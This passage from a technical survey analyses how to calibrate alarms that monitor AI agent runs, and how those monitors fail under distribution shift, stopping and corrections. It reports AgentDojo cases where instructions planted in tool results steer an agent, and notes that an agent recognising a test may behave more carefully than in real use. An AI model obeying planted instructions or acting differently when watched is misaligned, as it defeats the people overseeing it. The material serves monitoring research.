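- the detection rate at the threshold that gives exactly the allowed false-alarm rate on the test runs, to show how much detection the calibration method gives up;
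- the lead over all failing runs, including missed ones;
- the share of alarms that would be right at the failure rate the operator expects;
- the same figures for a simple rule, such as one that uses only the number of steps.

Each rate should also be reported with the number of independent runs or tasks it is based on. If a monitor catches half of 38 failing runs, a 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 34% to 66%. If it catches half of 400, the interval is about 45% to 55%.

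## When new runs differ from the calibration runs

False alarms can exceed their limit if an agent's new runs differ from the calibration runs, even with a good monitor and plenty of calibration data. Each guarantee depends on an assumption about how the two sets of runs are related.

| Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Average false-alarm rate, from the rank argument or conformal risk control | The new successful run is exchangeable with the successful calibration runs |
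| High-probability false-alarm rate, from the binomial rule | All successful runs, old and new, are independent draws from one distribution |
| Alarm when exact evidence reaches 1/α | The new run's scores follow the distribution for successful runs in the likelihood ratio |
| Limits on missed failures | The same conditions, applied to failing runs |

The false-alarm rate depends only on the distribution of successful runs' highest scores, so it stays the same if an agent starts failing twice as often but its successful runs get the same scores as before. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.04, a 5% limit on the average false-alarm rate can rise to 9% at most. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states this bound but calls it impractical to estimate the distance without knowing both distributions. *Conformal prediction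 beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the distance should compare scores rather than raw data, since the raw data can change a lot while the scores barely change.

### How deployment changes the scores

Suppose a monitor follows the normal model with an AUROC of 0.90, and its threshold gives 5% false alarms and 57% detection. If a new version of the agent raises every score by half a standard deviation, false alarms rise to 12.6%. If it lowers every score by the same amount, false alarms fall to 1.6%, which an operator who tracked only false alarms would take for an improvement, but detection also falls to 37%.

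In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) kept probes fixed while updating the models they read. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, left most probes working. Fine-tuning often made probes unreliable, especially those for private information, though probes for refusals were fairly stable. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning.

New tools can make runs longer, which gives successful runs more chances to set off a false alarm. If checks are independent, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate over ten checks has a 14.3% rate over thirty. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) similarly objects that the *Conformal Thinking* method's bound doesn't carry over to problems with different reasoning lengths.

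Users may also respond to the alarm, for example by rewording requests that tend to set it off. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies people who alter the inputs that a system judges them by. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes changes that are fixed in advance from changes that depend on the calibration data. Users who react to a threshold cause the second, harder kind, because the threshold came from the calibration data.

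An agent that suspects a test may behave more carefully than it does in real use. If the calibration runs come from a test environment that the agent recognises, its successful runs there may look unusually tidy, and the threshold will be too low for real work. The rate of missed failures can also exceed its limit, because the agent may fail in ways it never showed during testing. More test runs would have the same problem. The operator needs calibration runs from real use, with outcomes that someone checks afterwards.

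### The AgentDojo mismatch

In Gao's AgentDojo audit, false alarms exceeded their limit even though the agent, the attack and the code stayed the same. Each case combined a user's task with a malicious instruction planted in a tool result. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. The monitors predicted whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction, so a false alarm is an alarm on an attempt in which the agent didn't carry it out.

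Gao used 345 cases to train the monitors, 119 to calibrate them and 119 to test them, with different user tasks in each group. Of the calibration cases, 100 had at least one safe attempt that the monitor could score, and Gao took the highest safe-attempt score from each. For a limit of 10% false alarms, the binomial rule set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these 100 scores. The true false-alarm rate was at most 8.9% with 95% confidence, provided the test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

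The activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 test cases with safe attempts (18.7%). The monitor that read the visible text and the one that combined both sources each raised them in 15 (20.0%).

If calibration and test cases are exchangeable, every ordering of the 175 scores is equally likely. At least 14 test cases exceed the fifth-highest calibration score exactly when the top 18 scores include no more than four calibration cases. On average, the top 18 would include about ten calibration cases. The probability of four or fewer is 0.17%. This calculation allows for an unlucky threshold, because it covers every possible ordering of the scores.

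Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases had different distributions. That is still the more likely explanation, but the 1 in 570 figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The calculation treats individual cases as exchangeable, while Gao assigned whole user tasks to each group. If several cases share a task and get similar scores, a few unusual tasks can produce many alarms. In the extreme case where every task supplied three cases with the same score, there would be only about 33 independent calibration tasks and 25 test tasks, and 15 or more false alarms would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

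The excess in false alarms also depended on how many attempts Gao combined. With one attempt per case and new thresholds, the text monitor raised false alarms in 3 of 34 cases (8.8%) at the 10% setting, and the combined monitor did so in 4 (11.8%). At the 5% setting with ten attempts, no monitor raised more than two false alarms in 75 cases. A threshold can therefore keep false alarms within its target rate while a slightly lower threshold exceeds its own target on the same data.

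### One overall rate, different rates by task

The guarantees so far are marginal, which means they limit the false-alarm rate over all successful runs together. Suppose an agent successfully completes 900 bug fixes and 100 database migrations, and the alarm goes off on 18 of the fixes and 32 of the migrations. The overall false-alarm rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. But the rate is 2% for bug fixes and 32% for migrations, so a team that only does migrations would get false alarms on almost a third of its successful runs. A group that makes up a tenth of successful runs could have a rate as high as 50% without breaking a 5% overall limit.

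A change in the mix of tasks then breaks the overall limit too. If migrations grow to half of the successful runs, the overall rate rises to 17%, even though nothing has changed within either group.

In AgentDojo, the Slack tasks produced both of the text monitor's false alarms at the 5% setting and every correct detection by the three main monitors. The 14.3% false-alarm rate for Slack is based on only 14 cases, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 43%. Gao gives no guarantees for individual groups because several had too few cases.

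An operator can get a guarantee for each group by applying the rank argument within it and setting a separate threshold, but every group then needs its own calibration runs. At a 5% limit, 20 groups need at least 380 successful runs in total for the average guarantee and 1,180 for the high-probability guarantee with δ = 5%. If all 20 high-probability guarantees must hold together with 95% confidence, the simplest correction divides δ by 20. Each group then needs at least 117 successful runs, for a total of 2,340.

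These totals apply only if the operator can collect runs from each group equally. If one group makes up 1% of all runs and the agent succeeds on half of them, collecting 59 successes takes about 11,800 runs. Combining similar groups reduces the number of runs needed, but the guarantee then holds only on average across them.

### Outcomes that stopping hides

An alarm that stops runs also changes the data for the next calibration. The outcomes of stopped runs are unknown, so the only known successes are runs whose scores stayed below the threshold.

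Suppose an alarm starts with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the operator recalibrates it every month on that month's completed runs. Those runs exclude the highest-scoring 5% of would-be successes, because the alarm stopped them. If the operator sets a new threshold that 5% of the remaining successes exceed, the true false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. After ten recalibrations, it reaches 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The operator couldn't see this increase in the data, because each new threshold would appear to flag 5% of the successful runs.

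Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study a similar gap. Their system proposes a set of possible answers and learns the correct one only if the set contains it. Their algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best conformal predictor by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of examples.

For agents, a direct solution is for the operator to let each flagged run continue with probability q, and to record q. Each flagged run that continues and succeeds then counts as 1/q successes. A flagged run that would succeed if allowed to continue therefore contributes q × 1/q = 1 success on average, the same as if the operator had seen every outcome.

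For example, suppose 6,000 of 10,000 runs would succeed, and the alarm flags 300 of these along with 2,000 failing runs. With q = 10%, about 230 flagged runs continue, and about 30 of them succeed. Counting each of these successes as ten gives an estimate of 300 false alarms. Adding the 5,700 unflagged successes gives an estimated total of 6,000 successes, so the estimated false-alarm rate is 300/6,000, or 5%. The estimated count is unbiased. The estimated rate has a small bias because the total it is divided by is also an estimate, but this bias shrinks as runs accumulate.

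The estimate is less precise than one from full data. The number of flagged runs that continue and succeed varies by about five in either direction, so the rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. With q = 50%, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, but half of the flagged runs use their full budget.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses the same correction, called inverse propensity weighting, for human audits of selected cases. It adds that ordinary confidence intervals are no longer generally valid if the operator keeps checking the estimate or changes q in response to earlier results.

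A simpler option is to choose a random 10% of all runs at the start and never stop them. These runs form an ordinary calibration set, so the rank argument applies without weights. In the example, they include about 600 successes and give a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, slightly larger than that of the weighted estimate.

Either option requires that flagged runs can safely continue. If a run is about to make a payment or delete a database, the operator may have to set q to zero, and weighting cannot replace the missing outcomes. Running the rest of the task on a copy of the system can help if the copy behaves like the original. If only low-risk runs are allowed to continue, the estimate applies only to low-risk runs.

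### Reweighting the calibration runs

If only the mix of tasks has changed, the operator can give more weight to calibration runs on tasks that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example a weight w equal to the new probability of its input divided by the old one. For an alarm, the operator then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

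(total weight of calibration runs above the threshold + w of the new run) / (total weight of all calibration runs + w of the new run) ≤ α.

With equal weights, this is the earlier formula (k + 1)/(n + 1). In the migration example, migrations rise from 10% to 50% of successful runs, so each migration gets a weight of 5 and each bug fix a weight of 0.56.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% after a simulated one. Weighted intervals contained it 90.8% of the time after the shift, but this figure varied more between repetitions.

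The variation grows because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 900 bug fixes and 100 migrations have an effective sample size of 360 at the new mix, almost two thirds less than the actual 1,000.

The method assumes the weights are correct. Tibshirani and colleagues used the true weights in this test, but an operator usually has to estimate them. The method also assumes that every kind of task in the new runs appeared in the old data, and that runs on each kind of task succeed as often and get the same scores as before. It therefore suits a new mix of familiar tasks, but not a new model version, which can change the scores on every task. If the assumptions hold, the operator can estimate the weights from incoming tasks without waiting for outcomes.

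If outcomes arrive regularly, adaptive conformal inference can instead adjust the error allowance after each one. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation* used this method to forecast agents' quality scores. The forecast intervals widened by 35% after new agent releases and later narrowed. The method controls the error rate only over the long run, so it can't guarantee the rate in the first days after a change.

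### ToolChain-CRC's drift margin

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) addresses a wider range of changes, including less reliable tools and document searches. It limits the share of all runs that the system accepts despite failure, rather than the false-alarm rate. It combines a run's step scores S₁, S₂, … into one score, 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…, and if that score is too high, it triggers an intervention such as another search, a safer tool or a human review.

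To handle drift, the method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones. It then adds a margin for what the weights may have missed:

margin = L × D + √(log(m/δ) / (2n_eff)).

D measures how far current runs are from the weighted calibration runs, and L is how fast the failure rate can change with that distance. m is the number of candidate thresholds, and n_eff is the effective sample size. The theorem behind the margin assumes that runs with similar measured features have similar risks. If a new kind of tool failure doesn't affect those features, D can stay small while the risk rises. The operator also has to estimate L from old runs, which may not show how risk changes under new conditions.

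Opoku and Banahene calculated the margin on simulated runs with a target of 8%. After the shift, the median margin was 67.5 percentage points, far too large for a useful guarantee. The system intervened on 97.7% of runs, so at most 2.3% could have failed and been accepted. The actual figure was 0.3%. They present the margin as a warning that calibration data no longer match current runs, and it is more useful for that than as a bound.

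Another test used a simple agent that searched public text passages and used a counting tool. After the searches were made harder, 35.5% of runs failed but were accepted when calibration used only the final answer. A fixed threshold on the whole run's score reduced this to 22.9%, and ToolChain-CRC reduced it to 5.5%, below the 8% target. ToolChain-CRC intervened on 86.4% of runs, mostly because the test was so hard that searches failed on 91.4% of tasks. The 5.5% is a share of all runs, and ToolChain-CRC accepted only 13.6% of them, so about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed.

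The theorem doesn't explain this success. At the mean effective sample size of 321, with 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 5%, the statistical part of the margin alone would be 10.9 points, more than the 8% target.

### Alarms over a stream of runs

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes one unusual observation from a change in the process that generates the observations. The same distinction applies to alarms on agent runs. If an alarm is designed to flag at most 5% of successful runs and it flags 5%, it is working as intended. If the share rises to 15%, something has changed, even if each run looks ordinary by itself. The operator should stop or review a single flagged run, but a change across the whole system means the threshold can no longer be trusted and needs to be recalibrated.

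Sequential tests also work here if each observation is a whole run instead of a step. To test whether the false-alarm rate is still at most 5%, the operator can start with an evidence value of 1, double it after each successful run that was flagged, and multiply it by 0.90/0.95 after each successful run that wasn't. If the rate is 5%, the value doesn't grow on average, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 1. By Ville's inequality, the value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

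If the true rate rises to 10%, the evidence takes about 145 successful runs to reach 20, compared with about 31 if the rate rises to 20%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that its detector also reacts faster to more harmful changes.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a more general test of this kind. The test uses labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper limit on the old error rate, then updates a lower limit on the new error rate as outcomes arrive. The alarm goes off when the new lower limit exceeds the old upper limit by more than a tolerance the operator chooses, so changes that do little harm don't trigger it. The new data may drift gradually, but the outcomes must be independent.

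One experiment tested whether distorting images of handwritten digits raised a classifier's error rate by 10 percentage points. Of the three distortions shown, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the least noticeable to people.

The test needs accurate outcome labels, though they can arrive late. An operator who stops every flagged run can't use it to track false alarms, because no one sees whether those runs would have succeeded. The operator can solve this by letting a random tenth of runs finish even if they are flagged. Only those runs then count towards the test, so detecting a rise in the false alarm rate to 10% takes about 1,450 successful runs instead of 145.

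#### Testing for any change

Kumar and colleagues tried a conformal martingale as an alarm within single runs. This kind of alarm can also test whether new runs are still exchangeable with old ones. It reacts to any change, even a harmless one, that affects the conformal p-values.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces these unnecessary alarms by reweighting the old data when the inputs change. If the weights account for the change, the evidence for an alarm stays low. A second martingale tracks only the inputs, which helps to identify the cause of an alarm. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting, as might happen when an agent receives a flood of unfamiliar tasks. If only the main martingale does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as might happen when a new model version does the same tasks.

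WATCH detected harmful changes on three datasets after an average of 116 to 190 observations, while the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537 to 803. Both methods were limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. When both were allowed occasional false alarms over a long period, the gap was much smaller, and on one dataset it almost disappeared. The datasets covered medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, and none contained agent runs.

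The first four versions of the *WATCH* paper left out the assumption that a change may depend on which observations came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and given a counterexample to their original theorem. Their experiments satisfy the assumption, but an agent that updates its memory after every run, or a user who reacts to the latest alarm, might violate it.

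Comparing every new run with the same fixed calibration set can also cause false alarms. Suppose 9% of successful runs exceed the fifth-highest of 99 calibration scores, because the set happened to contain too few high scores. Then 9% of new successful runs get a p-value of 5% or less, and the evidence of a change can keep growing although nothing has changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges that, for this reason, it has no proof for its martingale alarm. In tests on four classifiers, the alarm's false-alarm rate was at most 1%, but only over the periods tested. Adding each new run to the comparison set avoids the problem but makes slow drift harder to detect.

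## When acting on an alarm improves results

Acting on an alarm can make results worse even if the alarm stays within its error limits on new runs. Restarting an attempt, for example, helps only if that attempt is going worse than the agent's usual attempts at the same task. A monitor can have a high AUROC without detecting such attempts, because it may only distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

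### A predictor that never looks at the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times. It solved the first task nine times and the second task once. Their predictor ignores what happens during each attempt and scores it by its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second.

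The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the second task and the success from the first, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In another 18, both runs come from the same task and their scores tie. In the last pair, the first task's only failure scores below the second task's only success, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 18/2)/100, or 0.900. Within either task, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.500.

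The 0.900 is a pooled AUROC, which compares runs from all tasks. Within-task AUROC compares only failing and successful runs of the same task by the same agent. If a share w of all pairs come from the same task and agent, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC of the other pairs.

In the Django example w is 18%, but it shrinks as a benchmark adds tasks. In the single-agent datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of pairs contained runs from different tasks. In the multi-agent datasets, nearly all pairs contained runs from different tasks or different agents. Improving from random to perfect on the remaining 0.07% of single-agent pairs would raise a monitor's pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

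### What monitors detect in repeated attempts

The largest dataset in the study contains 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. A monitor trained on the runs so far gave these results:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only the failure rate for that task and model | 0.945 | 0.500 |

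In a second dataset of 67,074 runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first twenty turns, although the pooled AUROC was about 0.66.

Published monitors did no better early on. EarlyEval reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the second dataset before the agent had done anything, when its predictions could only be based on the task. After five steps, its within-task AUROC was still between 0.45 and 0.52. Probes that read the activations of two other agents averaged 0.51. Overall, early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

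Bad runs were easier to recognise in weaker agents. Across 17 models, the weakest had a within-task AUROC of 0.83 and the two strongest had 0.44 and 0.49. The models differ in more than ability, so this is only an association, but it suggests that results from small agents may not carry over to the best current ones. The study also can't rule out weak signals, because for one probed agent it had enough data to exclude a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not 0.53.

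Srinivasan and colleagues studied 147,002 coding runs, including the same 67,074 by Qwen3-Coder. After 20,000 tokens, 88% of the Qwen3-Coder runs still in progress had run a test, yet the within-task AUROC was about 0.50. It rose to 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, but by then only 23% of runs were still going, so stopping runs based on this signal would have saved little.

### Hard issues, weak models and bad runs

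When a benchmark combines runs by several models, a monitor can also score better by recognising which model is running. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, separated these effects using 3,492 runs by seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each issue once, and 994 runs failed. Their monitors were text classifiers that read the run so far, without the issue text or the model's name.

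Among the 2,840 runs still going after 20 steps, the monitors had pooled AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.63. A score based only on how many of 16 other models failed on the issue reached 0.92. When predictions already used the issue's difficulty and the model's identity, adding a monitor's score changed the AUROC by an amount statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 versions tested.

Shi and Assunção also compared runs by different models on the same issue. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't measure within-task AUROC as defined above. The monitors scored 0.60 to 0.61, while a score based only on each model's overall failure rate reached 0.72. The monitors ranked about 68% of pairs correctly when the weaker model failed and the stronger one succeeded, but only 42%, which is worse than guessing, when the stronger model failed. They had apparently learned to recognise the weaker models'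 style.

The right response to a failure depends on its cause. Retrying helps after a bad run, a stronger model may help if the first was too weak, and an issue that no available model can solve needs a person or should be dropped. In a smaller dataset where two older Llama models attempted 522 issues at least four times each, differences between issues explained 53% of the variation in outcomes and differences between repeated runs explained 42%. Bad runs were therefore common, and retrying could have fixed many of them, but an alarm that mostly flags hard issues triggers retries where they are unlikely to help.

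Choosing a model for each issue barely improved results. The best of the seven models solved 76.8% of issues, and at least one model solved 86.8%, but that gap could arise by chance from giving each issue seven attempts. A router that chose a model for each new issue gained 0.4 percentage points over always using the best one (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 2.9).

### When stopping pays under a token budget

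An operator with a fixed token budget can stop a run and spend the remaining tokens on a new attempt. Suppose an attempt takes 60,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, so new attempts yield on average one success per 120,000 tokens. After 20,000 tokens, the current attempt needs only 40,000 more. Stopping it therefore yields more successes on average only if its chance of success has fallen below 40,000/120,000, or one in three.

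The scores so far lower the chance of success from one half to one third only if they are twice as likely in failing runs as in successful ones. In the normal model used earlier to convert AUROCs into detection rates, a monitor with a within-task AUROC of 0.55 would produce evidence this strong in about one run in 20,000. With an AUROC of 0.84, it would do so in 58% of failing runs and 12% of successful ones.

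Stopping a run is harder to justify if the operator already concentrates on tasks the agent usually solves. If attempts succeed 90% of the time, stopping the current one is justified only if its chance of success falls below 60%, which requires monitor scores that are more than six times as likely in failing runs as in successful ones.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared stopping runs with allocating the budget better across tasks, by replaying recorded runs under fixed budgets. Each policy repeatedly picked a task, drew one of that task's recorded runs and counted its tokens against the budget. The goal was to solve as many different tasks as possible. The allocation policy favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token. It based these estimates on another model's results and updated them as outcomes came in.

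With a budget of 2 million tokens, an agent based on Qwen3.6 solved 162 of 500 tasks under the allocation policy, 53 when it took the tasks in turn, and 173 under a policy that knew every task's true success rate. With a second agent, the researchers tried using a real monitor to stop runs after five turns. This solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the allocation policy made no detectable difference.

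The researchers then simulated better monitors. With a budget of 10 million tokens, adding a monitor to the allocation policy began to help when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84. With 5 million tokens, the monitor needed an AUROC of about 0.93, probably because a smaller budget goes mostly to tasks the agent usually solves. On the Qwen3-Coder data, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

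These break-even points depend on the tasks and the budget. The allocation policy also benefited from information an operator may lack, namely each task's average token cost and another model's record on the same tasks.

Srinivasan and colleagues replayed restarts at 20,000 tokens, with a combined cap of 75,000 tokens for both attempts. In one of their four settings, letting every run continue solved 28.7% of tasks, restarting the half with the worst monitor scores solved 20.7%, and restarting a random half solved 18.7%. The monitor beat random restarts by 2.0 points, of which 1.7 came from restarting hard tasks more often and only 0.2 from restarting worse attempts. Across all settings, thresholds and caps, continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens than restarting in 216 of 224 comparisons. Restarts did badly partly because the new attempt had to repeat the early exploration with only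 55,000 tokens left.

### Why early stopping still saves tokens

Early stopping can save tokens without telling good attempts from bad ones, so these results need not conflict with its savings, such as the 60% of tokens that Ruan and colleagues' cascade saved in its best case.

Suppose an agent always fails on half of its tasks and always solves the rest, using 60,000 tokens per run. An alarm that recognises the hopeless tasks after 20,000 tokens saves a third of all tokens with no false alarms, although within-task AUROC is undefined because no task has both outcomes. An operator who could recognise the same tasks from their descriptions would save half of the tokens by never starting them. Evaluations of early stopping should therefore compare it with skipping or postponing hard tasks, as well as with running every task to the end.

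The restart experiment by Wang, Lyu and colleagues suggests that their FailFast alarms largely worked this way. At the 25% false-alarm setting, 80 of the 194 stopped runs by Qwen3.6-27B would have succeeded, and restarting all 194 from scratch produced 81 successes. The stopped attempts were hardly worse than the agent's usual attempts at the same tasks. Restarting from scratch helped the weaker Qwen3.5-9B somewhat more, raising its success rate by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. This fits the finding that weaker agents' bad runs are easier to recognise.

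Stopping runs early can be useful when an agent usually fails. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learned readable rules from past runs. A simple rule of this kind fires when an agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. They tested their learned rules on an agent that solved only 18% of its coding tasks. Stopping saved 34.5% of tokens and lost 13.6% of the successes. If more tasks of the same kind are waiting, using the saved tokens on them would give about 32% more successes with the same total number of tokens. The operator would still have to check whether choosing easier tasks at the start does better.

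### Recovery, disruption and the break-even failure rate

Instead of stopping a run, an alarm can trigger a correction, such as a warning to the agent. This rescues some failing runs and derails some successful ones. Let p be the share of runs that fail without corrections. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that succeed with corrections, and the disruption rate d is the share of the original successes that fail with them. Corrections change the success rate by

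p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive when p × (r + d) is greater than d, so corrections help only if

p > d / (r + d).

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use this condition to decide whether to turn corrections on. In one of their tests, the agent Qwen-3-8B answered 58 of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly without corrections. Corrections recovered 7 of the 42 failures and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, so r was 17% and d was 19%. The break-even failure rate was 53%, above the actual 42%, and corrections reduced the number of correct answers from 58 to 54.

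A limit on false alarms also limits the harm from corrections, because a correction can only disrupt runs that the alarm flags. With a 5% limit, d is at most 5%, even if every wrongly flagged run goes on to fail. If the alarm catches 35% of failures and the correction fixes a fifth of those, r is 7%. With d at 5%, corrections then improve results if more than 5/12, or about 42%, of runs would fail without them. If corrections ruin only a fifth of the wrongly flagged runs, the break-even failure rate falls to 12.5%.

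### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The monitor in these experiments, which Vasudev and colleagues call a critic, was a small language model with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. The table shows the best result from these two methods, each tried with and without rescaling the critic's probabilities.

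| Benchmark and agent | Success without corrections | Best success with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

Corrections lowered MiniMax's score on HotpotQA by about 26 points. The agent often abandoned a correct answer, started searching, triggered more corrections and ran out of steps. The share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Nearly all the harm came from corrections in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer.

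The critic had a very high false-alarm rate for whole runs, which its AUROC did not reveal. The system allowed at most three corrections per run. In the test with 58 correct answers, 78 of the 100 runs reached that limit, although only 42 would have failed. The critic must therefore have interrupted at least about 36 of the 58 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of at least 62%. Its threshold was a predicted failure probability of 60%, which did not limit the share of successful runs it interrupted. An alarm calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate would not have interrupted most of those runs, so the experiment is stronger evidence against relying on AUROC than against using calibrated alarms.

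Better prediction alone would have had limited benefits, though. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that correcting only the runs that were going to fail would have raised success on HotpotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points, compared with 6.7 to 11.0 points for running every task twice and always picking the better result.

#### The ALFWorld pilot

Before the full ALFWorld test, Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks with Qwen-3-8B, which failed 89% of the time. They estimated a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The agent failed more often than the break-even rate of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so they predicted that corrections would help.

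The disruption rate was almost five times the recovery rate, but corrections still recovered more runs than they disrupted because there were far more failures than successes. In 1,000 such runs, corrections would recover 107 of 890 failures and disrupt 62 of 110 successes. Vasudev and colleagues confuse rates with numbers of runs when they write that d/r was below 1 wherever corrections helped on ALFWorld. This is true of the numbers but not the rates.

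The pilot was small. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three per task, in which corrections recovered 16 of 134 failures and disrupted 9 of 16 successes. If each changed outcome were equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption, at least 16 of the 25 would be recoveries about 11% of the time. Undoing actions raised success by 4.7 percentage points in the pilot and 2.1 points in the full test on 202 tasks, where warnings raised it by 2.8 points.

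Both rates also include changes that corrections didn't cause. An agent with an 11% chance of success on every task would, on average, fail 89% of the tasks it had solved if it tried them again. To separate this randomness from the effect of corrections, an operator can run the pilot tasks twice without corrections and once with them.

### When the same risk calls for different actions

A run's chance of failure doesn't determine whether help would change the outcome. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and compared letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best for 46%, and quitting was best for 48%, where the expert could no longer rescue the run. No threshold on the risk score could separate these two groups.

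Training the same kind of model to predict the value of handing over, instead of the risk of failure, reduced the average loss compared with the best option from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale that combines task success with penalties for steps and handovers. Improving the calibration of the risk scores had no such effect.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of handovers handed 35% of tasks to GPT-5.4 and succeeded on 45%. A rule based on failure risk handed over more tasks (48%) but succeeded on fewer (37%). The controller's advantage was small on two sets of reasoning problems, in one case because the available help was too weak to change much.

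Sometimes the best response to an alarm is to wait. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Intervene?* that agents operating computers and websites corrected 725 of 1,403 errors themselves, often within a few steps. A monitor can therefore correctly detect an error and still interrupt a run that needed no help.

### What a false alarm costs

With a 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 runs that would succeed. The next table estimates how many of those 50 successes the user loses under each response to the alarm. The restart figures use the loss rates that Wang, Lyu and colleagues measured for Qwen3.6-27B at their 10% and 25% settings. The figure for undoing actions comes from the HotpotQA test with Qwen-3-8B, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

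| Response to the alarm | Successes lost per 1,000 | Other cost of the 50 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | 50 | None |
| Restart from scratch | 14 to 18 | 50 new attempts |
| Restart with the earlier edits available | 4 to 8 | 50 new attempts and some extra steps in the old ones |
| Undo the latest action and retry | 9 to 15 | Extra steps, and possibly more alarms |
| Ask a person whether to continue | None if the reviewer decides correctly | 50 reviews and the delay |

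#### Restarting and rolling back

The number of successes lost in a restart also depends on when the first run ends. When Wang, Lyu and colleagues cut runs off immediately at the 25% setting, sometimes in the middle of an edit, 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs that would have succeeded failed after the restart. Waiting until the edits had settled reduced this to 8.8%.

Rolling back preserves more of the run than a full restart, but it requires choosing how far back to go. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) uses conformal calibration to find a set of steps that should contain the decisive error 80% of the time, then restarts from the earliest step in the set. On two sets of mathematics problems, the better version of this method succeeded on 77% and 75% of runs, while restarting from the single most suspicious step succeeded on 76% and 71%. These differences are within the experiment's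 noise.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo what it has already done outside that state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that a restored agent may repeat an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment, or regain a permission that should have expired. A restart can also repeat a payment. One remedy is to record irreversible actions and check that record before resuming.

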